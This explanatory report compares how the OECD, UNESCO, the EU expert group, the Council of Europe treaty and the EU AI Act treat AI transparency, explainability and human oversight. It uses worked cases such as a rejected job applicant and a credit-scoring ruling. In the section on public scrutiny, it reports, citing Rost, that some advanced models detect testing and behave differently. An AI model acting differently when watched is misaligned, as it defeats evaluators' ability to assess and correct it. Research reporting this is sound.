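# How international AI ethics instruments define transparency and human oversight

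## The instruments and what force they have

International AI ethics instruments are formal texts in which governments or government-appointed experts set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The first intergovernmental one dates from 2019. Three demands recur in them. Transparency means giving people information about an AI system, its use and its outputs. Explainability means being able to give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. These are working definitions, as the texts differ on the details and even more in legal force.

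Five of them matter most:

| Instrument | Author or adopting body | Main addressees | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (2019, revised 2023 and 2024) | OECD Council | Adhering governments and all "AI actors" | Not binding; a political commitment |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019) | Expert group appointed by the European Commission | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Not binding |
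| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO General Conference | Member states | Not binding, but with a duty to report |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe | States and the European Union | Binding on its parties once in force; not yet in force |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI | Binding, in stages |

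### What difference legal force makes

Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant after a purchased program ranks her application near the bottom. She asks what part the program played, and nobody tells her.

Under the AI Act, the firm that developed the program and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer, who uses it at work, is the deployer, and the applicant is an affected person. The law firm Osborne Clarke prints the current definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer that builds such a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. The Act covers affected persons in the Union but does not define the term.

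If the applicant's country has adhered to the OECD Recommendation, both firms "should" have given meaningful information, but neither broke a law by withholding it. At most, the omission could lead to an embarrassing passage in a report on how the country implements the principles.

Once the treaty is in force, a government that has ratified it is obliged to the other parties to adopt adequate measures on transparency. Employers have only the duties that national law imposes to carry this out. An individual could perhaps try to rely on the treaty directly in a country whose courts apply treaties, but its principles are a poor basis for a lawsuit. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes them as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality".

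An EU regulation applies directly, without national legislation, so the employer itself has a duty to tell her about the program. For most breaches of this kind, an authority can impose a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. National governments still have to appoint the authorities and set the rules on penalties, and this has considerably affected the timetable.

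So, depending on the instrument, "transparency" can be an expectation among governments, an obligation of a state or a duty of a company, regardless of what information the word covers.

### The recommendations and the guidelines

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation sets out five principles, including transparency and explainability, for everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, including companies and ministries. Human oversight appears as an example of a safeguard under the principle on human rights and democratic values, rather than as a separate principle. Five further recommendations cover national policy on matters such as research funding and workers' skills.

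Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the principles. By the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them, including the European Union, according to *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy site. In the post, the OECD defends the lack of binding force because it lets governments fit the principles to their own conditions and pace. The OECD is defending its own instrument, but one clear practical advantage is that the Council could revise the text twice in five years without waiting for any parliament to ratify the changes. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it clarified what information AI actors should provide, and added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

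The OECD Recommendation on AI gives AI actors a lot of discretion. They should provide information "appropriate to the context", and they need to explain what led to an output only "where feasible and useful". Under the OECD's classification, a Recommendation does not bind members as a Decision does, although adherents are expected to do their best to implement it.

In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought the principles to governments outside the OECD, such as China, India and Russia, but gave the principles no additional legal force.

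The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI came out a month before the OECD text, in April 2019. Their author was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society whom the European Commission had appointed. No government adopted the guidelines, and anyone may follow or ignore them. They contain seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
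2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The guidelines have no legal force, but they have influenced later law. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) restates all seven of their principles as non-binding. The Act itself turns some of them into requirements for high-risk systems, which are systems in listed sensitive uses or in regulated products. Human oversight, transparency, robustness and data governance each have an article among these requirements. Societal and environmental well-being does not, and the Act leaves it largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

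UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, produced the detailed text with the widest government backing. Its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, when the agency had 193 member states. The Recommendation addresses those states both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and also offers guidance to companies. States apply it voluntarily, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit it to their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it.

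The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023 and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.

Several other texts cover similar ground, all of them without binding force:

- The G7 countries adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct on 30 October 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Transparency there mostly means public reports on what a system can and cannot do. The code contains no duty to explain a single decision to the person it concerns.
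- The UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI stays closer to the main five. It encourages notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions, outside the military domain.
- The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, repeats the familiar principles for companies but departs from the others on oversight. It invites a company to choose how far people take part according to the risk, and one of the options is that they take no part in the decision.
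- The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) addresses its member states. It gives much more space than the European texts to skills, data and infrastructure.

### The treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature on 5 September. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The negotiators removed the phrase "human oversight" from the articles before adoption.

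The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 revision, and the AI Act uses nearly the same one.

The instruments differ in how tightly they bind. According to the Council of Europe's report, which is an aid to understanding the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation, the treaty creates no new human rights. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing law is enough. New measures can be legislation, guidance, circulars or agreements with industry. How strict they should be depends on the severity and probability of the harm, which each party assesses for itself.

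The treaty's principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A party that chooses the second option must still address the risks and cannot reduce its existing human rights obligations. But the measures may be voluntary, so the party could meet its obligation without placing any duty of transparency on a private employer or bank. The drafters expect such parties to develop their approach over time, but the treaty does not require them to.

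Each party must declare which option it takes when it signs or ratifies. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, and other EU law may contribute. The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, can wait until they ratify, so nobody can yet say how much of the private sector the treaty will cover.

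If the EU uses the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies in the EU, any delay in the Act also largely delays the treaty's effect on them.

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, including those carried out by private contractors. Other international law, including human rights treaties, still applies to those activities. The exemption is meant to be narrow. The treaty still covers the civilian use of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether, because the Council of Europe has no mandate for them. The treaty has no court of its own that could rule that a government has interpreted "national security" too broadly.

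The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, by the Council of Europe's count (2026), but a signatory takes on the treaty's obligations only by ratifying it. Only the European Union has done so, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database showed no further ratification on 23 October.

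The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately, so the obvious candidates for those three are the 15 member states that have signed, including Norway, the United Kingdom and San Marino. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

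### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU opted for binding rules on AI, while regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU's AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI by risk, from practices it prohibits to systems that carry few or no duties. A provider outside Europe, in California for example, has to comply if it puts a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

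Entering into force is not the same as applying, and the Act's duties start on different dates. In July 2026 the EU moved some of the most important ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies from then |
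|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The general starting date, including most transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; new prohibitions concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
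| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

The law firm COBALT (2026) warns readers not to overlook Article 50 amid news of extended deadlines. The Commission has published guidelines on that article, and a voluntary code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated content.

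The high-risk duties include human oversight and most of what providers must tell deployers. They start 16 months later than the original Act provided for the listed uses, and a year later for regulated products. The European Union delayed them mainly because, according to the amendment's preamble, the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. The job applicant turned down today therefore cannot yet rely on the employer's duty to tell her about the program. The amendment did not move the date of her right to an explanation under Article 86, so formally that right has applied since August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a hiring tool as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so she probably cannot use the right before then.

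The amendment also weakened a duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently and now must take measures to support that understanding. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. But the amendment gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

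A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no final date. A hiring program on sale in November 2027 could stay in use for years without having to meet the Act's human oversight requirements, depending largely on which software updates count as a significant change in design.

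## Transparency: what must be disclosed, and to whom

The instruments use "transparency" for at least four different things. A company may have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark pictures and text as AI-generated. It may also have to disclose what a system is for, what data went into it and where it fails, or let outsiders such as researchers and journalists examine it. A company can do one of these fully and neglect the others. For example, the maker of a chatbot can put "You are chatting with an AI" at the top of the window and keep everything else about the system secret.

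Most of the texts also include explanations of individual decisions under transparency, but people can only ask for an explanation once they know that AI was involved.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

All five main texts contain some form of this demand. They differ mainly over what triggers it.

Under OECD principle 1.3(ii), AI actors should "make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems, including in the workplace". This wording has not changed since 2019. The OECD defines stakeholders as everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, "directly or indirectly".

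The European expert group's guidelines also state, under the heading "communication", that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system and that the system should not present itself as human. People should also be able to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights require it.

UNESCO's disclosure provision is the widest. Under paragraph 38 of its Recommendation, companies and other AI actors should tell users if AI supplies a service or product, or if staff supply it "with the assistance of AI systems", and people should know when a decision about them is based on AI. People can therefore be entitled to notice even if they never interact with the system. The reason, given in paragraph 37, is that without transparency people may be unable to challenge a decision effectively, and liability rules may not work.

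The Council of Europe treaty requires each party only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system are told they are not dealing with a human. This requirement is in Article 15, separate from the treaty's article on transparency.

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people are informed they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate this requirement with many examples. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a general line such as "Services on this website use AI", is not. With financial advice or AI companions, where people are more easily misled or may become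 attached, the provider will probably have to repeat the notice. Providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, must design them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act.

The provider does not have to give notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", since people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, but a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes still needs the notice.

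Deployers have notice duties of their own. Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, a shop that uses cameras to sort visitors by age must tell them it does so, although the Act does not require it to explain why. The employer's duty to tell job applicants about a hiring program is another deployer duty.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July, the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines and postponed formal adoption because the translations were not ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, provides the text in 23 languages and describes it as adopted. The law firm Faegre Drinker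 (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their primary reference.

### Marking what AI has made

Marking a chatbot's output is meant to help people who come across it elsewhere, such as on social media weeks later, because a notice helps only the person using the chatbot.

Neither OECD principle 1.3 nor UNESCO's paragraphs 37 to 39 contains a duty to mark AI-generated content. The closest OECD provision is on "information integrity", which the OECD added to a different principle in 2024. Article 8 of the Council of Europe treaty obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", including on the identification of AI-generated content. The treaty's explanatory report gives labels and watermarks as examples of ways to identify such content, subject to their availability, their proven effectiveness, the state of the art and the type of content.

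The AI Act divides the task of disclosing AI-generated content between provider and deployer. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. The provider can use, for example, a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content, or metadata, which is information attached to the file. The European Commission says people exposed to the content must also have access to a tool that detects the mark.

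Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content, but people cannot see a hidden watermark. The Commission addresses this by treating "first exposure" as the moment when somebody who wants to check the content opens the detection tool. The mark therefore does not inform people who have no suspicion that would lead them to check.

The duty covers summaries and substantial rewriting, since these change the meaning or style of a text. It does not cover spelling correction, translation, source code or single words. A narrow exemption also covers technical material that stays inside a business, such as engineering designs.

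Deployers must supply the visible label for only two kinds of content. The first is deep fakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of a person who never lived can count. The second is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer can omit the label from such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and a spelling check is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

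The Act does not require private individuals to label deep fakes they make at home and post, even if thousands of people see them. The provider's hidden mark may then be the only sign that the content is fake.

The code of practice on marking, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply. According to Faegre Drinker, providers who sign it generally commit to several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers to labels on deep fakes and certain texts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For companies that sign, the authorities will mostly check whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. The Commission expects them to compare their measures with the code's, for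 instance in a "gap analysis", and warns that they may face more requests for information. The code will therefore probably be used to judge all companies' measures, even though signing is voluntary.

The deadline for older systems has only just passed, so it is too early to know how well the marks survive in ordinary use.

### Information about a system's purpose, data and limits

OECD principle 1.3(i) is about a general understanding of AI systems, to which the 2024 revision added "including their capabilities and limitations". Before the revision, a firm could perhaps have satisfied this part of the principle with a page on how machine learning works, but now the page should at least also cover what such systems do badly.

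The revision changed the last two limbs more. In 2019, limb (iii) was only about enabling affected people to understand an outcome, and the "plain and easy-to-understand information" belonged to limb (iv), on challenging it. The OECD moved the plain information to limb (iii) and extended it to the sources of the data, but attached the condition "where feasible and useful". *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the information as moving from limb (iii) to limb (iv), which does not match the current text. Overall, the revision lengthened the list of information and gave AI actors a new reason not to supply part of it.

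The treaty's explanatory report has a longer list, which includes a system's purpose, its known limitations, the assumptions and engineering choices behind it, the training methods and details of the data. But the wording is mostly "could" and "may". The Council of Europe lists "appropriate artificial intelligence actors" as the first recipients, and adds other stakeholders "where necessary and appropriate". It uses firmer language for the persons concerned, whom transparency "should" include informing about the types and level of automation behind consequential decisions, and about the risks. The report also counts copyright holders among the beneficiaries, since information about training data can help them enforce their rights.

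The European expert group's guidelines place part of transparency under "traceability". Developers should document the datasets, how they gathered and labelled the data, and the algorithms. A company could do this without showing the records to anyone. The records are mainly useful to whoever later has to find out why something went wrong. The guidelines cover disclosure separately, under "communication". Users and professionals should learn what a system can and cannot do and how accurate it is.

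Article 13 of the AI Act has the most exact list, and the narrowest audience. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the information goes to deployers, so that they can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions for use that contain, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- its level of accuracy, and how the provider measured it
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
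- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people
- where appropriate, information about the data used to train and test it
- the measures for human oversight

If a program that ranks job applicants is less accurate for people with career gaps, for example, the employer should find this in the instructions that Article 13 requires from December 2027. An applicant ranked near the bottom may learn from the employer that a program was involved, but Article 13 gives her no right to see the instructions, which would help her most to judge the program.

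### Opening AI to public scrutiny

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states in paragraph 39 that transparency allows for "public scrutiny that can decrease corruption and discrimination". Where there is a serious threat to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". The paragraph does not specify who should receive them or who decides whether a threat is serious enough.

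Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that how much such sharing would achieve depends on why people cannot understand the system. One of Rost's cases is COMPAS, a statistical program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret. Although the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify how COMPAS worked, in *State v. Loomis* it allowed judges to go on using the program, provided it came with written warnings and was not the deciding factor. Rost thinks forced disclosure would remove most of the problem, because a reviewer with statistical training could then assess the program.

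Some of the most advanced models, however, detect when researchers are testing them and behave differently, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's internals and training records does not solve this. Rost was the only rater, covered only six cases, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. UNESCO's provision can also be expected to achieve less today than when its member states adopted it, because the Recommendation mentions code and datasets but not weights, the billions of numerical settings a model acquires in training. A large language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and its code explains little about it.

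The AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It also sets up a public database in which providers must register most high-risk systems in listed uses, with a closed section for police and migration systems. Authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only as a last resort, and they must keep it confidential. Any sharing of code like the kind UNESCO describes therefore happens between a company and a regulator, without public access.

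### Whether anyone can breach a duty with so many qualifiers

Almost all of these demands come with conditions. The OECD says AI actors should give information that is "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the "state of art". UNESCO says the right level of transparency depends on context and impact, and that transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security. The Council of Europe lists more competing interests: privacy, trade secrets and other confidential information, national security, the rights of third parties, public order and judicial independence, "as well as other considerations". Parties to its treaty must strike "a proper balance" between them.

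Arguably, nobody could ever breach a duty like this. Suppose a bank publishes two sentences about its credit-scoring system, and a customer complains that this is too little. The bank replies that two sentences are appropriate to the context, that current technology does not allow a better description, and that more detail would reveal trade secrets. Each reply may be honest, but the bank itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it has every reason to decide in its own favour. If nobody can overrule the bank, whatever it discloses counts as appropriate. A government can do the same with the treaty, since it strikes the balance itself and the list of considerations is open-ended. *Loomis* arose under American law and not under any of these texts, but it shows that trade secrecy can prevail even when a person's liberty is at stake.

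The Council of Europe treaty leaves much open because it is meant to work in countries with very different legal systems and in an "extremely wide variety of contexts". A fixed list of disclosures that suits a hospital may be useless for a spam filter. The OECD also wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". That was reasonable in 2019, when few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay, and a detailed list from that year would probably seem dated today. Too much disclosure can also lead to what the European Commission calls "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them.

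I would not be right to conclude from the wording alone that the duties are empty, because ordinary law is full of such wording.

Drivers and doctors owe only "reasonable" care, and courts regularly find that they failed to take it. This standard works because a judge applies it afterwards, regardless of what the defendant thinks is reasonable.

By that test, companies can breach the AI Act's transparency duties. Article 50(1) has few qualifiers, and the provider of a customer-service bot that claims to be human has no real defence. Article 50(2) has more, because the marking must be effective and robust only as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art. But the European Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter that does not depend on a particular provider's resources. A small firm that released an image generator without any marks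 could not use a lack of engineers as a defence. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

The state of the art is a weaker safeguard. The Commission defines it as what the field accepts as good practice, excluding research that is still experimental. If most providers settled for marks that disappear when a user takes a screenshot, these might become accepted practice. The code of practice should help prevent this if the Commission keeps it up to date. Under Article 13, an authority can easily establish that a provider left out the accuracy figures, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a system is "sufficiently transparent".

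A party to the treaty would breach Article 8 if it had no transparency measures. Weak measures would probably comply, although the balance the party strikes must leave existing human rights law intact, and a human rights court could still find a violation of that law. A company can plainly fail to follow the OECD and UNESCO texts, for example by disclosing nothing, which is not "meaningful information" in any context. But no court or authority is responsible for deciding whether a company has failed, so in borderline cases the argument about the bank is largely correct.

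### A hard case: the message that an employee signs

An energy company uses an AI assistant to answer complaints. When a customer disputes his bill, the assistant reads his message and drafts a reply, which an employee looks over and sends under her own name. Who has to be told about the assistant?

| Text | The employee | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Should know | Unclear |
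| EU expert group's guidelines | Should know | Probably no notice |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Should know | Should know |
| Council of Europe treaty | Depends on national measures | Depends on national measures; probably no notice |
| AI Act | Notice, unless the AI is obvious | No notice if she properly reviews the reply, but a hidden mark in the text |

The employee's case is the easier one. She interacts with the assistant at work, which is the situation described in OECD principle 1.3(ii). The AI Act also requires the provider to inform her that she is interacting with AI, unless the company has trained her and she knows what she is using. In that case, the European Commission considers it obvious that she is dealing with AI.

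The customer is a stakeholder under the OECD's definition because the assistant affects him at least indirectly. But the OECD text covers "interactions with AI systems", and it is unclear whether reading an email from a person counts as one. UNESCO's wording applies much more clearly. The company provides its service "with the assistance of" AI, so it should tell him that.

The treaty may not apply, because it focuses on systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a billing dispute rarely involves such interference. Even if it did apply, the notice in Article 15 is for people interacting with a system rather than a human, and this customer is dealing with a human.

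Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act does not require a company to notify a customer when its staff use AI tools to write a reply to a billing complaint. The European Commission uses almost this example, reasoning that the staff stand between the system and the customer, so there is no direct interaction. Article 50(4) does not require a visible label on the reply, because private correspondence is not published text. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, and answering billing complaints is not normally a high-risk use.

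The marking duty in Article 50(2) still applies. The assistant has written new text that leaves the company, so the exemption for internal technical material does not cover it. Human review removes the duty to label published text, but not the provider's duty to mark. The customer therefore has no right to be told that AI wrote the reply, but he should be able to find out if he runs it through a detection tool and the mark has survived the employee's edits. If she had written the reply herself and used the assistant only to correct her grammar, it would carry no mark.

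All this assumes that she actually reads the drafts. The Commission exempts AI replies that people have "properly reviewed and sent", but adds that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid the duty. It does not define proper review for a private message. For published text, the reviewer has to check the facts, and an authority might apply the same standard to private messages.

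Now suppose the company changes a setting so that each draft goes out after one minute unless the employee stops it. She can still intervene, and the customer may receive the same words under the same name. But the customer should now get a notice, because the employee no longer reviews and sends each message. Article 50(1) places the duty to notify on the provider, who cannot see whether employees read what they send. If the provider offers the automatic setting, it presumably has to include the notice in that setting.

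## Explainability: the reasons for a decision and the chance to challenge it

People who learn that AI contributed to a decision against them usually want to know why, and whether they can challenge it. The instruments cover both questions under explainability. Some call for an explanation of the individual decision, and others also call for an explanation of how the whole system works. They differ a lot in what the person can do with the explanation.

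### What someone has to explain

The Council of Europe distinguishes most clearly between explainability and interpretability. Its explanatory report defines explainability as the capacity to give sufficiently understandable explanations of why a system produced a prediction, recommendation or decision. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system produces that output, which involves making its internal workings and logic understandable to developers, users and the people affected. For example, a bank may find that its model would approve a customer's loan if her debts were lower. It can then explain that it refused the loan because of her debts, even if nobody at the bank can interpret the model well enough to know how it weighs debts against everything else. Conversely, an engineer may understand a model perfectly but give the customer an answer she cannot follow.

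UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the printed edition of the 2021 text, uses "explainability" to cover both a system's outcome and its workings. Paragraph 40 defines it as making the outcome intelligible, and extends it to the input, the output and "the functioning of each algorithmic building block", including how each block contributes to the outcome. Taken literally, this is the most demanding definition in any of the texts. Nobody can yet meet it in full for a large neural network, because researchers can explain the contribution of only some of its parts.

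In Principle 1.3(iii), the OECD asks for plain information on the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it, but it does not define explainability. Because of the "and/or", a firm could probably name the factors and leave out the logic. The OECD also asks for this information only "where feasible and useful", and does not specify to whom it must be useful.

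Under Principle 1.3(iv), people harmed by an output should receive information that enables them to challenge it. This provision does not contain the words "feasible and useful", so a company that cannot explain an output should still give people what they need to dispute it, such as the data it held about them. The principle's general conditions about context and the state of the art still apply.

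Under the European expert group's guidelines, an organisation should also be able to explain why it uses an AI system and how far the system shapes its decisions. This is useful to someone whose main objection is that an AI system was involved in the decision.

The texts also differ in how they relate explainability to transparency, which affects whether a company can offer one in place of the other. The Council of Europe treats explainability and interpretability as aspects of transparency, so a government weighs them against trade secrets and security like any other disclosure. The OECD pairs transparency and explainability in the title of one principle and does not separate them in the text. UNESCO says that if a decision's effects on a person are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low in risk, a meaningful explanation should come with the decision "in order for the outcome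 to be considered transparent". An authority that published its code and all its data would still fail this test if it refused the person's application without explaining why.

### From an explanation to a challenge

An accurate explanation does not help much if the staff who hear objections cannot change the decision. UNESCO's text addresses this most directly. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to obtain the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". This applies to companies as well as public bodies. Although no court can enforce it, this is probably the most practical provision on the subject in any of the five texts.

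The treaty addresses explanation and challenge through remedies for human rights violations. Article 14 requires each party to have measures for documenting relevant information and making it available to affected people. According to the Council of Europe, this information must enable them to exercise their rights effectively in proceedings about the decision. They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities, and in some situations a public interest organisation may complain for them. Under Article 15, existing procedural guarantees must remain effective when AI is involved, for instance through human review before or after the decision.

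These duties cover only systems that significantly affect human rights, and the information must be enough to support a challenge to a decision only if the system "substantially informed" it. Each party to the treaty interprets these phrases itself, within the limits of human rights law. A government might conclude that a risk score did not substantially inform a decision because the official also had other documents to consider. The treaty also allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests.

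The AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* on the European Commission's website. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on output from a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed uses, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision.

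Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation but does not oblige the deployer to reconsider its decision. A person who wants to challenge the decision has to take the explanation elsewhere, for example to a court or to the authority that handles complaints under Article 85. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

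Like the rejected job applicant, most people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use this right. Until then, they must rely on an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### The ruling on automated credit scores

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied showed her to have very good credit. It refused to say more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret.

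An Austrian court ruled for her in 2019, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough. She went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give her her data, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also thought it should supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

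The second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR's provision on access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It worked out the content of this right from its purpose, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, since they cannot do that without understanding the reasons.

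The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. Having a complex system does not exempt a company from this duty. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it described to the woman, it has to explain the real one.

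The Court of Justice also suggested that the national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual.

The Court ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the American judges could not examine the scoring method.

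The judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) also states that the Court interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute itself. The case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after the woman first won in court over a phone contract.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, thinks the same standard applies to Article 86 of the AI Act. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) relies on the shared words "meaningful" and "right to explanation", and on the shared purpose of enabling people to use their other rights. BEUC wants explanations to be good enough to reveal breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human monitoring, so that consumers can complain about them. It also wants companies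 to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one.

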